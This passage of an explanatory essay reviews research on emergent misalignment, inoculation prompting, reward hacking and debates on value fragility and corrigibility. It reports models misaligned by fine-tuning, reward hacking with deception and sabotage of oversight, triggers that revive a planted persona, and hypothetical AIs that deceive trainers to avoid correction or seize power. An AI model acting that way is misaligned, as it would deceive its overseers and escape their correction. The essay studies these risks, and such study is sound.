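|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
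| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Domingues and colleagues trained control models for 12 of the 13 datasets, using the same prompts with good answers. The control models' scores stayed near zero, so the harm came from the content of the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

The results at the two ends of the table need some caution. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B appears unaffected, but it has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method may have altered too little of the model to change its behaviour. The researchers trained each model on each dataset only once, so they can't tell how much the ranking would change with another seed.

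The usual eight questions missed some of these changes. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate on those questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

### How small the change to the weights can be

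A fine-tuned model usually differs a little from the original in billions of weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the change to something much simpler. Large parts of a model are tables of weights, and the simplest LoRA change to a table W is

W′ = W + c · b · aᵀ

where a and b are lists of numbers and c sets the size of the change. The entry in row i and column j changes by c·bᵢ·aⱼ. If the table has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the change affects 25 million weights, but 10,000 numbers describe it completely.

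Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice with a single change of this kind, and the model became broadly misaligned. A change that can be described very briefly can therefore alter behaviour across many subjects. The change was still large in size, because the setting that corresponds to c was deliberately large.

A short description can have such wide effects if the model already contains most of what the new behaviour requires. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations. Wang and colleagues separated GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, recurring patterns that often correspond to recognisable themes, and looked for those that became stronger after training on bad advice. The most influential feature was typical of toxic characters in text. Adding it to the original model's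 activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent, and the web pages most closely connected with these features included stories about villains and domination.

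On this account, fine-tuning acts like the gene fruitless or the bit in a navigation device, in that it selects something already there. The model's pretraining text included villains, so it had learned about them before it was fine-tuned on insecure code.

This would also explain why the direction of a change matters more than its size. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√5000, or 0.014, with any direction chosen in advance. A random change would push the model towards the villain about a seventieth as far as an equally large change aimed straight at it. This calculation is rough because a model has many layers and may have many harmful directions.

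*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a related experiment that supports the idea. Removing a small set of directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. But removing random directions from the activations isn't the same as adding random noise to the weights. A direct test would add noise of the same size as the harmful change and count the misaligned answers.

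Engineers routinely make harmless changes to weights by rounding them to save memory. In 2022 Tim Dettmers and colleagues showed that models with up to 175 billion weights performed as well as before when nearly all the calculations used 8-bit numbers. Rounding to 8 bits can move a weight by up to about 0.4 per cent of the largest weight in its group. Their tests measured prediction and accuracy, so a subtle change in the models' values could have gone unnoticed, but a large shift towards the kind of behaviour that training on insecure code causes probably would not.

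### One sentence added during training

A short instruction can change what a model learns from otherwise identical examples. Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to simple mathematics questions in capitalised Spanish. A model trained on them used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. The researchers then added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out when testing. This time the model answered in English, though still often in capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

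They call this inoculation prompting, and it also works against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, unpopular tastes and examples of cheating on tasks. The models still learned the narrow habits, such as writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general character. The classroom requests in the original control probably worked the same way.

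An instruction's effect depends on its meaning. One instruction that prevented misalignment told the model that it writes code for users, that its code often has a subtle error, and that it is otherwise helpful and honest. For a placebo, the researchers replaced the sentence about errors with a remark that users often ask for code. The placebo didn't prevent misalignment, though most of its words were the same. Single words matter too. Instructions that mentioned malice prevented almost all misalignment, while those that mentioned only being evil were somewhat less effective.

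An inoculated model may still misbehave when a test resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that fit the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Those 90 answers were paired with a distinctive formatting instruction. When the researchers used that instruction again and asked for the model's name, the models said "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time. Inoculating with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in nine of ten training runs. When the test also included the inoculation sentence, the rate was close to 100 per cent.

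Instructions with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the behaviour back. Edit distance rates an instruction and its negation as nearly the same, as in the note about waking the baby, and the inoculated models partly treated them that way too. *Inoculation Prompting* had shown that changing the meaning of a few words in training can undo the protection, so meaning mattered during training even though the models responded to similar wording in the test.

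The random seed also had a large effect. Among models with the same training data and settings, some never claimed to be Hitler with the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", while others did so in up to 90 per cent of answers.

The failure is less severe when a model trains on answers it wrote itself. GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions with an inoculation instruction in place. When the test included the same instruction, its misalignment rate was about 12 per cent if it had written the training answers and about 22 per cent if another model had written them.

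*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Instructions that bring back more of the suppressed behaviour produce activations closer to those from the inoculation instruction. This similarity helps predict which wordings will bring the behaviour back, even when they mean the opposite of the inoculation instruction.

### Permission to cheat

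Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task, for instance by writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a model that learned to do this during reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training process. The model also became misaligned in other ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues, telling the model that reward hacking was allowed substantially reduced this wider misalignment. Anthropic has since used such instructions, called inoculation prompts, in training its own models.

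A model that has permission to cheat still learns to cheat, so it differs from a model without permission mostly in what else it learns. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that later training on ordinary conversations left models misaligned only in some contexts, as in the experiments with insecure code.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a separate test of the same idea. Misalignment rose clearly once models started to hack their rewards, but not in training runs where they never learned to. Models given an instruction that presented hacking as acceptable scored about the same as models that never hacked. The researchers then tried giving the reason earlier, by training a model on invented documents in which reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief when asked and maintained it in a debate, but it still became misaligned when it later learned to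 hack. A reason that excuses hacking seems to prevent misalignment much better when it accompanies the hacking than when the model holds it as a general belief.

Reward hacking doesn't always lead to broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained a model that hacked its rewards on real coding tasks and found none by their strict definition, but they did find more deception and more sabotage of human oversight.

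### Several models under one set of written principles

AI companies also write principles for their models in documents called constitutions or model specifications. If small changes in how a model is made didn't matter, models trained to follow the same document should respond alike. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, using questions that force a choice between two good things.

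Researchers took 3,307 values that others had found in the replies of Anthropic's Claude models, paired them at random, and had language models write questions in which each pair conflicts. In one question, a user preparing for a board meeting needs a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will certainly halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the questions. Another model rated how far each answer favoured each of the two values, on a scale from 0 to 6.

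At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of about 300,000 questions, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. Such disagreement is unsurprising between models from companies with different principles. But OpenAI's five models also disagreed strongly with each other on thousands of questions, even though OpenAI trains its models to follow one published specification. The researchers asked three models to judge whether the answers complied with that specification. One of the judges, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five OpenAI models tested.

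| Sample of 1,000 questions | All five OpenAI models comply | All five fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Questions on which the five disagree strongly | 17.9% | 5.1% |

An answer failed if most judges found that it was ambiguous or violated the specification. Any two judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, and much of their disagreement came from interpreting the same principles differently.

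Models with the same specification can therefore behave quite differently. But the questions were deliberately hard, so these figures don't show how often models disagree in everyday use. A disagreement may also do the user little harm, as with Anna and Ben's Sunday trips.

### Adding and removing values in a simulated community

A simulation called CIVA tests what happens when agents with altered values live together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, placed 25 agents, all run by GPT-4o, in a community with three factories. Each day the agents choose where to work, talk to one another, and may give away resources or attack. Each must consume about one unit of resources a day to survive. If n agents work in a factory with maximum output C, it produces

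C/(1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

and its workers share the result equally. The three maximum outputs add up to 25 units. If the agents spread themselves evenly, by this formula they produce only about 17 units a day between them, so they can't all live on current production for long.

The researchers used written instructions to emphasise or remove one value at a time from a standard psychological list of ten human values. They measured the population's average size relative to its starting size. Emphasising or removing conformity made almost no difference. Removing benevolence or security quickly led to population collapse, and emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low. Removing respect for tradition led to a brief boom.

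These results fit the earlier distinction between values that an outcome depends on and values that it does not. The outcome also depended on how many agents had a changed value, but the effect was not proportional. When the researchers removed benevolence from some agents, the outcome changed abruptly at around a quarter of the population, or about six agents. When they emphasised power, the abrupt change came at around three quarters.

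CIVA shows that a few lines in a prompt can decide whether a simulated community survives. It provides less evidence about the effects of slightly wrong values, because the researchers removed or emphasised whole values rather than slightly changing their weights. Resources are also scarce, which leaves the community little room for error.

### Changes that leave conduct much as it was

Most of these experiments tested changes that researchers expected to have large effects. Studies of more ordinary changes often find much more stability. In 2024 Jared Moore, Tanvi Deshpande and Diyi Yang asked several language models roughly 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, in different phrasings and languages. The models' answers to questions about values were fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, and more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving, than on controversial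 ones, such as euthanasia.

Changing how quickly a model learns also seems to matter less than changing what it learns. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule on one narrow dataset to look for a model that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example, so the result that stayed stable was a harmful one. They could also predict from the model's activations before fine-tuning how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

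Different seeds usually give similar results on the task a model was trained for, but not always on others. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT, differing only in their seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All of them scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. But their scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. The seed likewise made a large difference to the inoculated models only when the cue was present.

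Researchers have also tested whether further training on harmless examples reverses misalignment. Wang and colleagues no longer found misalignment in a model trained on insecure code after training it on 200 such examples. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and still found misalignment in 0.41 per cent of answers with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate on the standard questions.

Some of the fastest recoveries may also be illusory. In experiments by Rao and colleagues, 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed enough to realign a model, and further bad advice didn't misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

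### The most cat-like image

All of these tests measure how a model responds to particular questions. None of them identifies the outcome that the model would rate highest, which is what the argument for fragility is about. A closer test, proposed in the comments under Grace's 2019 post, is to find the image that a cat classifier rates most cat-like and see whether it looks like a cat.

To find such an image, a program starts with random pixels and calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the cat score. It makes those changes, then repeats this many times. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google trained a network on 10 million still images from YouTube without telling it what the images showed. One unit in the network came to respond to cats, and the image the researchers calculated for that unit resembled a blurry cat's face.

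A worse result came in 2015, when Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced images that no person could recognise but that leading classifiers labelled with up to 99.99 per cent confidence. One classifier labelled a picture of static as a lion with certainty. The classifiers were good at recognising ordinary photographs, so this is the kind of isolated error that random testing misses.

Researchers can get more natural pictures by restricting the search, for example by penalising noisy patterns or requiring the score to stay high when the image moves slightly. But these restrictions add knowledge about what pictures look like, and searching for the highest score does not by itself lead an optimiser to follow them.

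Changing the classifier is more promising. In 2019 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used a classifier trained to label images correctly even after small changes chosen to mislead it as much as possible. When they adjusted images to raise this classifier's score for a category, they got recognisable objects. Such training makes the score change less abruptly as the pixels change, so any tall spike in the score has to be wide, as with the dial. The training offers no guarantee for images far from those in the training data.

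In 2023 Robert Geirhos and colleagues built networks in which the usual search for the image that most activates a unit produced whatever picture the researchers chose, yet the networks processed ordinary photographs as before. Even a convincing picture of a cat could therefore come from the search method rather than from what the network had learned about cats.

Grace's comparison with generated faces thus holds for some learned concepts and some ways of searching, but the image that an accurate classifier scores as most cat-like can still contain no visible cat. The experiments on over-optimisation found that language models fail in a similar way when they optimise a learned reward too strongly.

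### Knowing what people value and acting on it

A model can represent a value without acting on it, just as a fraudster may understand honesty as well as anyone. Some people take a chatbot's sensible answers to moral questions as evidence against fragility, but those answers show only that it has learned a good deal about human values.

When researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B to give risky financial advice, its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. They then took a pattern of activations linked to honesty from the original model and added it to the fine-tuned one, and the score rose to 79.4 per cent. The fine-tuned model could still use the pattern, so fine-tuning had not erased what the original had learned about honesty. However, its rate of misaligned answers fell only from 40.7 to 24.2 per cent, so making it more honest didn't fully restore its other behaviour.

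If a model's behaviour can so easily fail to match its understanding, somebody might use that understanding directly, by having the model score possible futures and having another agent pursue the highest score. The model's own motives would then matter less, but the agent would be searching for the future that the model rates highest, just as the program searched for the most cat-like image.

Bad answers in a conversation are also weak evidence of what a model would do with real power. A model that recommends robbing a bank in one reply may give sensible advice in the next, and in most of these tests it can't carry out a plan. The agents in CIVA act over many days, but only in a small world with simple rules. An agent with wide powers could do harm that none of these tests would reveal. People could also notice a bad plan and stop it, which tests of single answers don't account for.

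## Which measure of similarity says something useful

Tests of single answers can't show what an agent with wide powers would do, so it would help to know how far its values are from people's. That requires choosing a way to measure the distance.

Readers raised this problem as soon as Yudkowsky published *Value is Fragile* in 2009. One commenter objected that its central claim wasn't properly defined. The commenter suggested listing the possible value systems in some order and claiming that a random sample from the list would lead to dull futures, and thought this might well be true if the list started with the shortest descriptions. Another commenter questioned Yudkowsky's remark that the "vast majority" of possible agents would soon stop exploring and repeat the best thing they had found. This commenter argued that if two mutations are equally likely but one drives the other extinct, the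 winner should count for far more. Someone replied that an evolved alien species had a medium chance of having something like human boredom, but that a paperclip-maker that grew out of self-improving code had only a low chance.

### Can a machine learn the right distance?

The 2009 comments were about how to weight different value systems. Ten years later, the discussion of Grace's doubts turned to how to measure the distance between those systems.

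John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought Grace had answered the oversimplified argument that any distance from human values ruins everything. In his version, the difficulty is that nobody knows which measure of distance to use or how to write it down. Two outcomes that an AI represents as nearly the same may be very different to people. He added that values certainly are fragile on many mathematically simple measures.

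A simple measure of similarity between two pictures is the number of pixels that differ. Shifting a beach photograph slightly to the left changes almost every pixel but nothing that matters. Painting out the head of a distant swimmer changes only a few dozen pixels, but may turn a picture of somebody swimming into a picture of an empty sea.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that a machine can learn the measure. Simple handwritten rules for recognising pictures or speech are fragile too, yet machine learning does both tasks well. Shah blamed the data for the absurd mistakes that image classifiers make. He thought a system that could also touch, hear and act on things would come to understand the world much as people do.

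Wentworth answered that a system can predict the world well with concepts that differ from ours. For safety, it has to treat two things as similar when people do, and we can't check this because we can't write down our own measure of similarity. Shah predicted that a vision system with rich enough data would acquire roughly the human concept of a tree, though probably not of a Christmas tree. Wentworth accepted this for trees but not for values. People mostly agree about what a tree is but disagree about values. A person's values also cover situations that never arise, so a record of what they did leaves a lot out. A system could also, in principle, predict everything people do without using the idea that they want things.

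His point about prediction is weaker than it looks. Predicting a person atom by atom is possible only in principle, and information about what people want is very useful for predicting what they write with limited computing power. Language models have since learned a good deal about human values from this kind of prediction, much as Shah expected.

Shah and Wentworth were also partly answering different questions. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted a way to verify it. Wentworth compared safety research to building the longest bridge in the world. Records of millions of earlier bridges might suggest that a standard design would stand if scaled up, but an engineer would insist on simulating the new bridge first. Another commenter objected that if the world ends up safe, it doesn't matter whether anyone verified it. That is true afterwards, but it doesn't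 help someone deciding today whether to build. The experiments with insecure code support Wentworth here, since some models passed the standard test and still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training.

Shah conceded that freezing a learned measure and then making the agent much more capable would be reasonably likely to go badly, though he wasn't sure. He expected agents to keep learning instead. He also wanted an AI that tries to help, as a personal assistant can without knowing all of an employer's values, rather than one that guesses human values and optimises them. Wentworth thought this only moved the problem to defining "help" and "want", which is also hard.

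### The same values in different surroundings

About a year later, Turner reviewed the discussion and concluded that people had been arguing about different claims. He described fragility as how much the worth of the outcome changes when the main agents' motives change. This depends on which changes we consider and on what he called the dynamics, such as how hard the agents search and how the society around them works. Someone who expects a single AI to seize power quickly may call values fragile, while someone who expects many supervised AI services may disagree, even if both agree on how far the AIs' values are from ours.

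In the example with heavy-tailed errors, an agent chose well when it searched moderately, but little better than at random when it searched much harder with the same value function. Turner's own example was recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media. If they had arrived in a society that already managed such technology well, people might have given them less of their attention, and flaws in their training would have mattered less.

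Turner still defended Yudkowsky's original claim that a future needs to inherit human values. Something has to push the world towards what people want, because no plan serves every goal. Suppose you pack a suitcase for a stranger who needs either skis or a swimsuit, and only one fits. If you pack skis with probability p, you fail a swimmer with probability p and a skier with probability 1 − p, and one of these is at least a half. Turner had proved a similar result for agents that make repeated decisions, showing that if you know nothing about the true goal, you can't guarantee that you will lose less than half of the attainable value.

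That shows only that a future without such a push would not be optimised for people. To conclude that it would be nearly worthless, Turner added that a decent world for people takes resources that agents with most other purposes would do better to use differently. This is a good argument about the paperclip agent, but it doesn't cover an agent that wants nearly everything people want.

Wentworth preferred to leave the dynamics out. If we work out which distances make values fragile, we can reuse the answer for any story about the future by asking which distance applies. If one AI takes over suddenly, the relevant distance depends on what that AI treats as similar. In an economy of AI-run companies, it may depend on profit, so two equally profitable factories count as alike even if one poisons a river.

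They eventually agreed on a formulation. Let A be the set of states that an agent can bring about. For which changes from f to g, and for which sets A, does the regret f(x_f) − f(x_g) stay small? A captures much of the dynamics. If people can always switch the agent off before it poisons the river, A contains no states in which the agent has poisoned it. But A doesn't include how hard the agent searches, so we would have to specify that separately. Turner liked the formulation but hadn't decided whether it would lead to good theorems.

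### Steep and flat directions

As an example of a possible answer, Wentworth suggested starting at the best state and measuring how fast value falls in each direction. When brewing tea, the only direction is time, but most states can change in many ways at once.

Take a shower with separate hot and cold taps. Let h be the change in the hot flow from its ideal setting and k the change in the cold flow, both in litres a minute, and suppose the shower is worth

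f = 1 − 0.1(h − k)² − 0.001(h + k)²

Starting from the ideal setting, opening both taps by an extra litre a minute makes the flow stronger but hardly changes the temperature, and gives a loss of 0.004. Opening the hot tap by a litre a minute and closing the cold tap by the same amount gives a loss of 0.4, a hundred times as much. The ordinary distance from the ideal setting is the same in both cases, because each tap has moved equally far.

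Near any smooth peak, the loss is approximately

½(c₁d₁² + c₂d₂² + …)

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the distances moved in perpendicular directions, and each c measures how sharply value curves downwards in that direction. We can find the directions and curvatures from the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of f. The directions are its eigenvectors, and the curvatures are its eigenvalues with the signs reversed. For the shower, the curvatures are 0.4 and 0.004.

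Wentworth used this model to show how constraints affect fragility. If a plumber links the taps so that they open and close together, every setting near the best one is nearly as good, but if the link closes one tap as the other opens, a small movement can ruin the shower.

However, an error in someone's values can do more harm in a flat direction than in a steep one. Suppose a friend sets the taps, and her scores have a small extra slope of 0.04 in one of these directions. By the formulas from the tea example, this moves her best setting by 0.1 in the steep direction and lowers the value by 0.002. In the flat direction, it moves the setting by 10 and lowers the value by 0.2, because value falls so slowly there that a slight bias shifts the choice a long way. If her values are right but she sets the taps imprecisely, errors in the steep direction do more harm.

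Wentworth acknowledged that this model has many problems. An important one is that it covers only states near the best one. An agent could match people's values perfectly in those states and still prefer a disastrous state far from them, as the railway agent prefers a crash.

### Can people correct the agent in time?

Grace thought that the outcome might depend mostly on whether people correct an AI's values faster than its influence grows. She pointed out that many individuals, companies and political processes already have aims that differ from broad human values. Laws, social pressure and campaigns restrain them, although these forces aren't perfectly aligned either. It wasn't obvious to her that imperfect AI would be worse than what we have now, and she thought it might even help.

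We can illustrate the race with invented numbers. Suppose AI systems make 1 per cent of important decisions, their share doubles every year, and people can no longer correct them once it reaches 50 per cent, which takes about 5.6 years. If people halve the remaining error in the systems' values every year, 2 per cent of the original error becomes permanent. If they remove only 30 per cent a year, 13 per cent does. The remaining error may do little harm if it is a slightly wrong weight, but it may be catastrophic if a value is missing.

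One commenter replied that misaligned people and organisations do limited harm today largely because they have similar amounts of power. No government has eliminated dissent, and no army has stopped terrorism. That limit would not hold for an actor stronger than most others combined, even if it gained its power gradually, through steps that each seemed worthwhile. Another commenter worried that AI might be humanity's last good chance to get its values right, so we could be stuck with any remaining errors even if the result improved on the present.

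Steve Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, suggested a way to avoid the race. An agent that understood and respected people's desire for control would presumably ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible. People could then correct it, even if it had become powerful very quickly. Researchers call this willingness to accept correction "corrigibility". Turner thought this point was underrated, because people would keep steering the future through such an agent.

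If Byrnes is right, an agent's willingness to ask people before doing anything drastic may matter more than the overall similarity of its values to human ones. An agent with strange tastes in music and food might be safe if it always asks first, while a closer copy of human values might be unsafe if it never asks. But the agent also has to recognise what people would regard as drastic. A gardener who asks before felling a tree may still drain the pond without asking, because he thinks nobody would mind.

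Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, thought that Grace's argument mostly holds for an AI that pursues a proxy but fails for one that deceives people. Training normally keeps an AI's goal fairly close to the intended one by correcting bad behaviour. But if an AI behaves well only to avoid correction, training has no bad behaviour to correct, so the AI's real goal could be completely different. Such an AI might also interfere with its own training. An AI that was honest during training but had slightly wrong values could start to deceive people afterwards if it saw that this would serve those values. Once an AI is deceptive, its good behaviour in tests is very weak evidence of its values.

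### Would other people's values pass?

If small differences in values are disastrous under extreme optimisation, the differences between people's values should be disastrous too. In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether most of us are, by one another's standards, like an AI that maximises paperclips.

Some of Yudkowsky's friends would accept a future that repeats the best experiences forever, or one in which people enjoy bliss without any contact with reality. In his essay, Yudkowsky treats both futures as worthless, so unless these friends would change their minds on reflection, their ideal futures are worth no more to him than paperclips. Even people who want only pleasure might settle on slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each might find little worth in a universe full of someone else's version.

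Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander to explain why such differences rarely show. People developed moral systems to fit the same familiar cases, so the systems all imply that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. Alexander compares them to railway lines that share a track through a city and then run to opposite sides of the map. Taken to extremes, one system leads to filling the universe with rats on heroin, and another to singing hymns for ever inside giant jewelled cubes.

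Nate Soares of MIRI expects the first AIs to be a tangle of mechanisms, with final goals that depend on the details of how the AIs resolve their inner conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects false beliefs but not unusual goals. Carlsmith replies that both points apply to people too. People also care especially about themselves and their families. If Bob wants whatever is best for Bob and Sally wants whatever is best for Sally, both can truthfully say "I want what is best for me", but they may compete for the same money.

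Taken far enough, the argument that correlations break down under extreme search would stop you trusting even your future self, whose values might shift after you read a book or fall in love. Carlsmith rejects that conclusion and thinks many people would create a far better future than paperclips, even with complete power. If the argument gives implausible results about people, we should ask what is different about AI. AIs may differ from people much more than people differ from each other, but the argument doesn't include a measure of that difference or a reason to think that people fall on the safe side of some threshold, and this answer needs both.

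Carlsmith also suggests that people live together despite their differences partly because nobody has complete power. But having several powerful AIs instead of one isn't enough if they all have pointless goals. Something with good values needs enough power to protect itself.

A commenter on the essay argued that if adding powerful beings with different values were always bad for us, population growth would be bad too, because every new person has slightly different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. But the commenter doubted that a selfish person would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The comparison works best if the newcomers trade and obey the law. The commenter accepted that AIs could be very bad for us if they were warlike or formed a coalition against people.

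### Values that only have to rule things out

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Carlsmith summarises it, they argue that current training methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards, that the world such an AI would like best would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent AI could take over and create that world.

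Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals leads to a nearly worthless future. He wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, instead of AIs with such goals. He thinks these dispositions can tolerate larger errors because they apply to actions rather than to the whole future.

He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. If caring about honesty stops an AI from lying its way to power, caring about schmonesty may stop it too, provided schmonesty also forbids the lies the AI will have a chance to tell. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about whether planning a surprise party involves lying, and we could still trust both with money.

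Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs, which he thinks requires a less accurate idea of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible. Similarly, an honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action.

Ruling out plans still leaves some optimisation pressure, because the agent looks for the best of the plans that remain. Suppose an agent wants to make money, and its 100 most profitable plans are all dishonest. If its rule has a 99 per cent chance of catching each dishonest plan, and the errors are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 gets through. The agent then picks a dishonest plan, because it is more profitable than any honest one. If only five dishonest plans are more profitable than the best honest one, the chance falls to about 5 per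 cent.

Carlsmith acknowledges this danger and wants people to limit the AI's opportunities as well as shape its motives. He also thinks it is hard to give a rule the right weight. If an AI cares too little about not lying, a large enough gain will outweigh the rule. If it cares too much, it may become useless because almost any action has some chance of counting as a lie.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect rules learned in training to fail in new circumstances. Today's AIs may only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligent AI would meet them constantly, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who had children. Desire for sex reliably led to children until people invented contraception. Carlsmith replies that developers may be able to make an AI more intelligent while it has no chance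 to seize power, test it at that level, and keep training it on the tasks it does. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on superhuman AIs with strange drives. A critic of his essay argued that an AI which only wants reward would behave well for as long as people could control it, so its good behaviour in new situations is little evidence of what it would do once they couldn't.

In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the book puts little weight on his old fragility thesis because current methods are unlikely to produce a near-copy of human values. He expects an AI to get some human values roughly right on its training examples, but to rank highest something very different from what its designers hoped for. Such an AI is close to human values when tested on familiar cases, but may be as far from them as possible when measured by the largest difference in how they value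 any one state.

Carlsmith doesn't think anyone has yet made a good case that corrigibility is fragile, and he would like to see one. Corrigibility would be fragile if a slight change in the rules that make an AI accept correction would probably lead the AI to seize power, even if it behaved identically in training. He thinks this question matters more than whether a slightly wrong long-term goal leads to a worthless future.

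### Six measures compared

People in this debate switch between several kinds of similarity. In the table, f is again the original value function and g is the altered one.

| Similarity | Does it depend on the encoding? | Can we measure it beforehand? | Does it limit the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual: number of edits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Genomic: number of different DNA bases | Partly, because the result depends on how we count gaps | Yes | No |
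| Average-case: average difference between f and g | Not on the wording, but on the scale and the states we sample | Yes, if we can sample both functions | Only if the sample covers every option well enough |
| Worst-case: largest difference between f and g | Not on the wording, but on the scale | Rarely, because random tests miss rare errors | Yes, to twice the difference |
| Learned-representation: closeness in a model's activations | Yes, because each model represents things differently | Yes, with access to the model | No known limit |
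| Regret-based: value lost, by f, when an agent acts on g | Not on the wording, but on the scale and the available options | Only if we know f and can work out what the agent will do | Yes, by definition |

Measures of similarity that guarantee similar behaviour are hard to obtain, but a measure without that guarantee can still be useful for prediction. For example, similar activations helped researchers predict which prompts would bring back behaviour that inoculation had suppressed. Counting differences in DNA bases seems less promising, since by one count two gorillas can differ about as much as a human and a chimpanzee.

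Regret can be large in one direction and zero in the other, as with the agent that wants at least one paperclip and the agent that wants as many as possible, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. To say how close an AI's values are to ours, we therefore need to specify whose values we use to judge the outcome.

### Is regret circular?

If we call two sets of values similar only when acting on one loses little by the standards of the other, then similar values lead to similarly good outcomes by definition. This would make the fragility claim false by definition but tell us nothing about any real agent. To find out whether an agent's values were similar to ours, we would have to let it act and see how much we lost.

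This objection is right about using regret alone, but regret can still be what we want to predict. Engineers call a bridge strong if it holds its load. That definition is useful because they can calculate the strength from the steel and the dimensions before anybody drives across. To avoid a circular definition of similar values, we need something other than regret that we can measure beforehand and that predicts regret.

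The 2e bound, EPIC and STARC are attempts at a useful measure of similarity. But they all require the true value function f, and nobody has written down f for human values. In practice, we can only ask people to judge particular cases, which gives us the average similarity over the cases we chose and may leave out an important one.

Past regret can also help predict future regret. If a shopping agent makes no serious mistakes in 300 randomly chosen purchases, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it makes them in fewer than 1 in 100. This isn't circular, because any of those purchases could have gone wrong. But the estimate applies only to similar purchases, so it doesn't cover what the agent would do if it controlled the family's savings or thought nobody was checking.

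### When similar descriptions are evidence

Similar descriptions can be good evidence of similar conduct if the same interpreter reads both. Suppose a baker has received 2,000 orders that each differed by one word from the standard order, and only 10 of the cakes came out badly. We can then estimate that the next one-word change has about a 1 in 200 chance of spoiling the cake. This estimate is based on that baker's record, so it may not hold for another baker, who might follow the new word literally and ruin the cake.

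A shared interpreter also fixes the language, so we can't invent one in which a helpful agent and a paperclip agent differ by one bit. The existing language may still contain such a bit, as OpenAI's training code did when a bug flipped the signs. The record therefore needs to include the kind of change we are worried about. For example, we can learn little from a record of misspelt cake orders about orders with the word "not" missing.

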